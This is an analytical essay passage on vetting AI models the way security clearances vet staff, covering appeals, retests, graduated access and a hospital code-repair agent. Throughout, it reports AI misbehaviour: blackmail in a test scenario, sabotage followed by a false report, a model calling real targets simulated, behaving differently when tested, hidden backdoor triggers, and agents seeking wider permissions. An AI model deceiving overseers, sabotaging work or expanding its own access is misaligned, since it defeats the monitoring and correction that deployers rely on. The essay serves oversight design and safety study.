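**The risk of error and the value of a safeguard.** The simplest safeguard is a second test for any model that fails the first, with the regulator refusing only those that fail both. In the earlier illustration, with one model in five dangerous, the first test failed 160 of 200 dangerous models and 128 of 800 safe ones. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it clears about 108 of those 128 safe models, but also 32 of the 160 dangerous ones.

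The second test clears 3.4 safe models for each dangerous one, so this kind of appeal does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model is less than 3.4 times as bad as withholding a safe one. For a powerful model, it is probably much worse than that. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would clear about 840 safe models for each dangerous one, and the case for allowing the appeal would be far stronger. A generous right to a retest therefore suits clearance applicants, among whom spies are rare, better than AI models if dangerous ones are common.

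A safeguard that brings in new facts can do better than one that repeats the test. For example, the developer might use the logs to show that a broken tool deleted the file and that the model had reported the loss. If such a review cleared 70 per cent of the safe models that failed and 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, it would free about 90 safe models and 8 dangerous ones, or about 11 safe models for each dangerous one.

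But the chance to explain also helps the guilty. Ames got past a polygraph examiner by telling a plausible story about his work, and Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. So a reviewer should give weight only to explanations that somebody can check, for example against a log of what the tool did.

The public has an interest in keeping dangerous models out of use and in getting the benefits of safe ones. The tester has a reason to keep its tests secret, much as the government has a reason to protect informants. A developer that sees a test can train the model to pass it without making the model much safer, as Anthropic found when it trained models on scenarios close to its blackmail test. But the tester could keep some scenarios secret and disclose the transcripts of others that the model failed, much as the 1960 order allows a summary in place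 of the evidence. Unlike an informant, a scenario that has become public can be replaced with a new one.

The timing of an appeal also matters, because winning later may not make up for the delay. Eldridge could wait for his hearing because he would get back pay if he won. A developer can release a stored model after a successful appeal, but nobody can compensate patients for thefts that the model would have prevented in the meantime. When the dispute is about autonomy, the hospital can let the model work during the appeal with an engineer approving each step, and the record of what the engineer rejected becomes new evidence. When the developer wants to publish the model's weights, the appeal has to come first, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

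### Respect and accuracy

People want a hearing for two reasons. The first is that ruining someone without listening to them is disrespectful. Powell quoted an earlier opinion that called the "right to be heard before being condemned to suffer grievous loss" basic to American society. A person can reasonably want a hearing for this reason even if the decision is certain to be correct. The second is that officials make mistakes, and the person they are judging often knows things they don't.

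The two reasons can come apart. A board that listened courteously to Greene but still relied on Hess and Harry would have respected him a little and corrected nothing. An official who secretly rechecked every informant's story might have corrected the mistake without showing Greene any respect. Most of the safeguards in the 1960 order do some of both:

| Safeguard | What it offers the person | How it corrects mistakes | Counterpart for a model |
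|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | An explanation for the loss | Shows what evidence would rebut the finding | Grounds sent to the developer and deployer |
| Reply | A chance to be heard | Adds facts the investigator lacked | Logs, training records, faults in the test |
| Cross-examination | A chance to face accusers | Exposes bad memory and malice | Rerunning the test with details changed |
| Finding on each allegation | Proof that someone considered the reply | Stops a weak ground from hiding behind others | A separate result for each test |
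| No finding on loyalty | Less stigma | None | Some protection for the developer's name |

If AI models have no interests, which people dispute, the second column is empty for the model itself. The third column does not depend on the model's interests. A test with a misconfigured tool gives a wrong result even if the model feels nothing, and the hospital's patients are harmed by the error. Warren's argument in *Greene* was also mostly about accuracy. He objected that the informants might be forgetful or spiteful and that nobody had checked.

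Some safeguards work better for models than for people. Cross-examination tests a witness's memory of something that happened once, whereas researchers can put a model back in the same situation and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### Who should be heard, and on what record

The developer can usually tell a reviewer the most about a refused model, because it holds the training records and can often explain an odd result. It also has the most to gain from a reversal. The deployer knows less about the model but more about the setting. A hospital, for example, can tell a reviewer that its test server holds no real patient records, which might make a restriction on autonomy unnecessary.

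Users and others affected by the model usually have no say in such a dispute, although they can be harmed both when a model is wrongly restricted and when it is wrongly released. A patients' group could speak for them. It might argue for release because thieves are stealing records now, or against it because nobody asked the patients whether they accept the risk.

The model's own account is useful mainly as a lead. Models describe their own dispositions poorly, and a deceptive one would defend itself skillfully. But if a model says its instructions permitted the action, a person can check them. Asking takes little effort, so a reviewer who thinks models might have interests has a second reason to ask.

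Nobody can respond usefully to a refusal without written grounds. Greene had to request a review of the board's decision before he knew what it had found against him. For a model, adequate grounds would identify the version tested, the restriction imposed and the conduct the tester fears. They would also give the number of test runs, how many the model failed, how often models believed to be safe fail the same test, and what result would lift the restriction. If a model is refused because too little is known about it, the grounds should state that, because the remedy is then more testing rather than a rebuttal.

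The reviewer should be independent of both the original tester and the developer. *Egan* restricted outside review of clearance decisions partly because outside bodies lacked expertise, but that objection does not apply to a panel of professional model testers. The harder problem is finding experts who neither work for the developer nor compete with it. The panel also needs the power to decide that a test measures the wrong thing. Otherwise it would confirm accurate results that should never have counted, as a fair judge would have done when applying the old rule on gay applicants.

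Retests need a limit because a dangerous model can eventually pass by chance. If it has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and the errors are independent, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 67 per cent chance in five. Reviewers should therefore consider all the results together, not just the latest. A different team should run the retest on scenarios that the developer has not seen. A developer that retrains the model first is asking for a decision about a changed model, but the earlier failures should stay on the record as evidence of what the retraining had to fix.

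All these procedures start with a refusal, so they don't correct mistaken approvals. An applicant who gets a clearance or a developer who gets permission to release a model has no reason to appeal. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off. A right to a written answer would not have let them block the release, but it would have required someone to explain why the good test scores outweighed their unease.

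## Proposals to vet AI systems as staff are vetted

An organisation that trusts the wrong model has to discover the mistake itself, because nobody appeals against an approval. Security specialists have long had the same problem with people, and since 2025 some have argued that organisations should manage AI models with methods they already use on staff.

Paul Martin, the critic of Britain's vetting system, and Sarah Mercer, who studies groups of AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute, argued early for vetting AI systems as staff are vetted. They outlined the case in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* and developed it in detail in *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). They point out that their definition of an insider, a person who betrays trust, still works if "entity" replaces "person".

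Two proposals from June 2026 concern the American government. One is the memo by Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The other is by Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina.

### Before and after trust

Martin and Mercer separate the measures an organisation takes before it trusts someone from those it takes afterwards, and add a category of "foundations", such as governance and culture, that support both. They accept that the usual checks on job applicants do not map directly onto a model, but they suggest rough counterparts, each of which has an obvious weakness:

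| Check on an applicant | Counterpart for a model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum vitae | Model card, the developer's published account of the model and its test results | The developer writes it, and no investigator has to verify it |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep | A retrained model may no longer behave as its entry describes |
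| Nationality and education | Where and how the developer built the model | Reliable and unreliable models can share an origin |
| Debts and associates | The training data, and the values that later training instils | Outsiders rarely see the data |
| Psychological assessment | Personality tests for models | Models' answers about themselves predict little |

The register looks the most useful of these. In 2025 Martin and Mercer found few cases to put in one, and their examples included a Chinese robot that had persuaded twelve others to leave their stations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed enough incidents to make a register informative. A hospital choosing an agent could look up its history there instead of piecing it together from company blogs.

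Pistillo and colleagues want each agency to test a model adversarially in a replica of the agency's own network. The agency would give the model the permissions that come with the job and try to get it to abuse them. The agency should learn more from this than from a general benchmark, because the models in the blackmail experiment were harmless or dangerous depending on their situation.

All three proposals also call for checks after a model gets access. Pistillo and colleagues ask for monitoring that promptly reports and blocks misconduct, and for further controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both the tests and the monitors. They want the government to define which behaviours disqualify a model, and to have procedures ready for containing one that shows them, revoking its access and formally reviewing the case.

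The proposals leave the list of disqualifying behaviours for others to write. An AI system that covertly extends its own permissions, switches off oversight or lies about what it has done would be easy to disqualify, since no honest worker needs to do any of these things. Whistleblowing is harder to classify. Pistillo and colleagues count it as a possible leak when a model reports something to outsiders without telling its deployer, but some people would want a model to report a serious crime. A usable list would also need mitigating conditions, like those in the clearance guidelines.

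Graves proposes a new post, an AI counterintelligence officer who works for the agency, not the supplier. The officer would track which data each model had accessed and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. The agency would recheck each model periodically, as it does cleared employees, to account for new threats, changes in the model's training and failures developers had discovered since the last check.

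Graves's most distinctive recommendation is that the CIA keep records, from the first day, of every report that an AI model helps to write. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years it would have AI co-workers helping to draft key judgements. She compares such a model to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of British counterintelligence and so influenced what his own service believed about its enemy. If the model proved unreliable, its developer could patch it, but only the agency could work out which of its own past conclusions to reopen, and it would need the records to do so.

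None of the three proposals shows that its measures work. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI systems. The word is "weak" in the journal version, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). Pistillo and colleagues are more confident, urging the government to address AI insiders "as it has successfully done with insider threats posed by government personnel". But they give no measure of that success, and there are counterexamples such as Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied on and off for two decades.

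Personnel security can offer AI developers and deployers good questions but few proven tests. The lack of proven tests is a bigger problem for predicting an AI system's behavior than for controlling it, because a barrier that stops an agent from deleting logs works whether or not anyone foresaw that the agent would try.

### Objections to treating models as staff

Government cybersecurity specialists have raised the most authoritative doubts. Six agencies from five countries, including America's National Security Agency, wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to protect them within existing cybersecurity frameworks. They also warn that governance designed for people does not always work well for autonomous agents.

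One of their scenarios describes a theft that even a perfect test of the model's disposition would not prevent. A company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, when it starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

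However, the agencies warn that agents may deceive people, hide flaws they have found, and behave differently under evaluation. Passwords and firewalls do not prevent a model from being dishonest. Treating agents as software addresses different risks from treating them as staff, so an organisation that does only one will miss some.

The comparison with insiders can also be used to argue against screening. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", a model that has learned a subtly wrong version of its organisation's goals. Because the model misbehaves only in use, no test before deployment can detect it.

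That conclusion is true by definition, but it leaves open how many dangerous models are of this kind, and some are not. Apollo's testers caught the early version of Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged work in runs where it had remarked that it might be in a test. A failed test is therefore still evidence against a model, even though the objection is a good reason not to rely on a pass.

Calling an AI system an "employee" may itself do harm. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues with 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, others that a colleague called Alex had, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

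Overall, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those who heard about Alex-3 monitored the work 16 per cent less intensively than those who heard about a tool. They also shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. One manager told the researchers that staff ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when the company's agent goes wrong.

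*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label reduced the number of errors found by 18 per cent, lowered individual accountability by 9 percentage points and raised the accountability that managers assigned to the AI by 8 points. These figures call for caution because, according to Krass, the clear effect appeared only in a subgroup, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. The finding is still worrying, because the subgroup is the organisations that have gone furthest in treating AI as staff.

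An organisation can vet AI systems as it vets staff and still hold people responsible for what the systems do. The bank BNY onboards its "digital employees" and monitors them continuously, but its chief information officer told Fortune (2026) that accountability "always remains with our people".

### How a model differs from an applicant

When an agency revokes a person's access, the person still remembers the secrets. Edward Lee Howard still knew about the CIA's Moscow operations after the agency dismissed him. An agency can shut down a model and delete its working notes, so secrets get out only if the model has already sent them. This weakens the case for refusing a model on a doubtful prediction, because the agency can try the model and withdraw it later.

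If a model is trained on secrets, its weights may retain them, so an agency would have to keep the model under guard even after it stopped using it. Pistillo and colleagues note that model training has reportedly already drawn on Department of War data. Copying also complicates revocation, because a good reason to distrust one copy of a model is usually a reason to distrust them all. An agency that relies on a single model could lose the use of all its AI systems at once, so it should keep a second supplier ready.

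Testers can also look inside a model, and they can keep probing if they have doubts, whereas an adjudicator with doubts about an engineer eventually runs out of people to interview. Graves argues that an institution able to inspect something it trusts will find it hard to defend not doing so. If so, the case for refusing a model merely because too little is known about it weakens as inspection tools improve.

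For now, inspecting an AI system may not reveal that it has been sabotaged. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood) cites research in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. The model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, and such triggers are nearly impossible to detect. A model sabotaged this way resembles Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency cleared her. A hospital or agency screening a model also usually lacks the training data, and often the weights, so it depends on the developer for much of the inspection.

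An applicant with a drinking problem may need years to show that it is over, whereas a developer can retrain a model and resubmit it in weeks or months. A temporary refusal is therefore less of a setback for the developer, which strengthens the case for refusing now and reviewing the model again later. But Crovitz and colleagues report that training meant to remove a hidden trigger has sometimes seemed to teach the model to conceal it, so the second review has to be at least as thorough as the first.

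Developers also retrain models that have already passed, so an update may replace the model the hospital vetted with a different one under the same name. Martin and Mercer warn of extra risk if organisations examine updates less closely than the original. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting a model's standing instructions until it no longer behaves as it did. Approval should therefore lapse when the version or the instructions change substantially, much as a clearance might if the agency could no longer be sure who held it.

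A tester can run thousands of trials on a language model, which Martin and Mercer call an "endlessly patient" subject, whereas an adjudicator has only one life to examine. If a model leaks data in a third of realistic trials, the hospital has better grounds for refusing it than the engineer's debt could provide for refusing the engineer. One bad trial is hardly enough to justify refusal, though, because the tester could easily run a thousand more. Neither conclusion is safe if the model recognises the trials as tests.

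A model has no childhood, former neighbours or convictions to investigate, although it may have months of logs from other customers. This short record is a reason to start cautiously, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. A model also has no debts, and the pressures on it come mostly from its instructions and surroundings, many of which the deployer controls. In Anthropic's experiment, the blackmail stopped once the researchers removed such pressures. An agency that cannot pay off an engineer's hospital bills can still stop giving a model conflicting goals. The case for refusal is therefore weaker when changing the assignment would remove the danger.

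The lack of legal punishment for models, however, gives an organisation more reason to refuse a model it doubts, or at least to rely on barriers that work without the model's cooperation. Hanssen and Ames both said that a greater risk of detection might have deterred them, and a cleared employee who sells secrets faces prison. No court can imprison a model, and Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled who should answer for what it does. The deterrence they discuss is aimed at outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an AI insider. A model may behave better when there are signs that it is being watched, but an organisation can't count on that as it counts on most employees' fear of the law.

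Martin and Mercer doubt that language models can intend to deceive, because the models lack consciousness in the human sense. A screener does not need to settle that question, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's false report about its sabotage would have misled its managers whether or not the model intended to deceive them.

### Tempting a model

The FBI would not normally pick an employee at random and offer money for secrets. Kelly (2025), a retired FBI special agent, explained why in *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation about insider threats and AI. Investigators need grounds for suspicion before they run a sting, partly because they might induce people to do things they were not predisposed to do. Employees also have constitutional rights that AI models lack. Employers do send their staff fake phishing emails, but Kelly had never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one.

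A tester may run tests on a model that an agency may not run on its staff, such as leaving a password where the model will find it and seeing what it does. This is a large advantage over the polygraph examiner, who can ask only about past acts.

Entrapment is still a concern when the subject has no rights, because it is partly a problem of evidence. Many loyal people will give way if investigators push hard enough, and the result then reflects the pressure more than the person. The same is true of models. Anthropic's researchers tuned the blackmail scenario to push hard, so a human defendant in Claude's position would have had good grounds to argue entrapment.

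A tester might try 200 versions of a scenario and find that the model misbehaves in one. Testing an employee this way would be persecution, but it is a reasonable way to look for a model's weak points, provided the tester also reports the 199 versions in which the model did not misbehave. The one failure justifies refusing the model access only if a similar situation could arise in the job. A hospital's AI agent may well find an administrator's password in an old file, but it is much less likely to learn at the same time that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent.

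Evaluators are free to tempt models, which strengthens the case for refusing clearance to a model that gives in, provided the temptation resembles the work it would do. Otherwise, its developer can fairly object, much as an entrapped employee could, even if the model itself has no standing to do so.

### Access in stages

Besides granting or denying clearance outright, agencies already clear people to different levels and can grant conditional clearances. With a conditional clearance, the network engineer might keep her access as long as she kept up her repayments, with a missed payment prompting a review. The agency would then make a series of shorter forecasts, each with newer information, instead of a single forecast about the next several years.

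An agency can divide a person's access only so finely, since a network engineer can hardly do her job with half the network closed to her. But a deployer can give a model access to one file or one tool at a time. Security specialists call the practice of granting only the access a task requires "least privilege", and Crovitz and colleagues point out that organisations already use it against human insiders.

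Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach for its own models. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It treats granting AI systems irrevocable high-stakes power as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution. Expanding autonomy in this way requires some measure of trust, and the developer should not be the only one to choose that measure, because it can charge more for a more autonomous model.

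In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six agencies give similar advice to organisations that deploy agents. They advise starting with limited access, widening it in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's autonomy. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderately risky actions, and requiring a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones.

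They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA, which co-wrote that advice, reportedly uses AI models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities, which seems both risky and sensitive. The agency may have safeguards that most organisations lack, but its reported practice suggests that demand for capable agents is pushing their use beyond what official advice recommends.

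The main weakness of graduated access is that good conduct at one level is limited evidence of good conduct at the next. Ames worked at the CIA for 23 years before he sold anything, and an agent that can only read files cannot show what it would do with permission to change them. The in-role tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose can partly fill this gap. Before widening an agent's access, the deployer can give it the wider permissions on a replica and observe how it uses them.

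Access also tends to grow without good reason. Employees change jobs and keep their old permissions, which Martin and Mercer call privilege creep. They add that an AI insider might persuade a manager to give it more access by claiming it could not finish its work otherwise. The six agencies would forbid AI agents from changing their own permissions and put expiry dates on any authority one agent passes to another.

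### From reading code to changing it

Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to find and repair flaws in its patient-record software. The agent starts with permission to read and can work up to making some changes unsupervised.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence the hospital requires first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Search a copy of the code that contains no patient data and has no internet connection | The developer's results for this exact version, including tests unlike its training, and a trial on a replica with planted flaws and a stray password |
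| 2. Propose | Write repairs for an engineer to check and install | 300 reports that match the logs, with no false account of what the agent did |
| 3. Change with approval | Install each repair after an engineer approves it | 1,000 proposed repairs with no concealed or harmful change, and proof that the engineers catch most of the bad repairs the hospital slips in |
| 4. Change alone | Install small, reversible repairs without asking | 3,000 approved repairs without a harmful one, and a clean trial on the replica with no engineer approving anything |

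Much of the benefit comes at the first step, when the agent can only read. In the earlier example, thieves stole patients' records through a flaw that a refused model would have found. A read-only agent could also have found it, and the engineers could have repaired it themselves. Read access still carries a risk, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be useful to a thief. Crovitz and colleagues describe least privilege as assuming that anything an agent can see may leak, so the copy has no connection to the internet.

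Approval at the third step takes a lot of time. If the agent makes 20 repairs a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the hospital's two engineers together spend more than three hours a day checking them. Crovitz and colleagues warn that people under this pressure start deferring to the agent. The experiment that Krass describes offers a small illustration. In one group, 98 per cent of managers asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45 per cent did when it was costly. The hospital should make second opinions easy to get, and it should keep planting bad repairs to test whether the engineers are still checking.

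The 3,000 clean repairs before the fourth step are weaker evidence than they sound. When something has not happened in n independent trials, a rough rule puts its true rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 repairs that limit is 0.1 per cent, so at 20 repairs a day and 250 working days a year, the agent could still install five harmful repairs a year. If the engineers catch only 70 per cent of bad repairs, the figure rises to about seven.

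The hospital would need 15,000 clean repairs, or three years' work, to show with the same confidence that the agent would cause less than one harmful repair a year. A faster agent would still need three years, because it would complete more repairs each year but also have more chances to do harm. The rule also assumes that future work will resemble past work, and a hidden trigger or a rare temptation would make that assumption false.

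The hospital therefore cannot justify the fourth step on the agent's record alone, and it also has to limit the damage a bad repair can do. It can restrict unsupervised work to changes that can be reversed automatically, have a model from another developer check each change, and keep the agent from writing to the logs. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because nobody had limited its permissions to the patch.

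The agent should never have unsupervised access to some code, including the code that controls who can open patients' records and what the agent itself may do. A strict reading of the six agencies' advice would have the hospital stop extending the agent's unsupervised access sooner, because all software that handles patient records is sensitive.

The hospital also needs rules for moving the agent back down. If a repair breaks a page, that is a reason to check the agent's competence and perhaps return it to the third step for a while. A false report or an attempt to change its own permissions is a reason to return it to reading at once. The engineers would then review everything the agent had installed alone, as Graves recommends for intelligence agencies.

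A new version of the model should not start at the step its predecessor had reached. At 20 repairs a day, the 3,000 approved repairs take about seven months, so a hospital that repeated the whole process for every update might never reach the fourth step. Instead, the hospital can have the new version redo the old repairs on the replica within days and compare the results, which no employer can ask of a new recruit. If the two versions differ in ways the engineers cannot explain, the new one goes back to proposing repairs.
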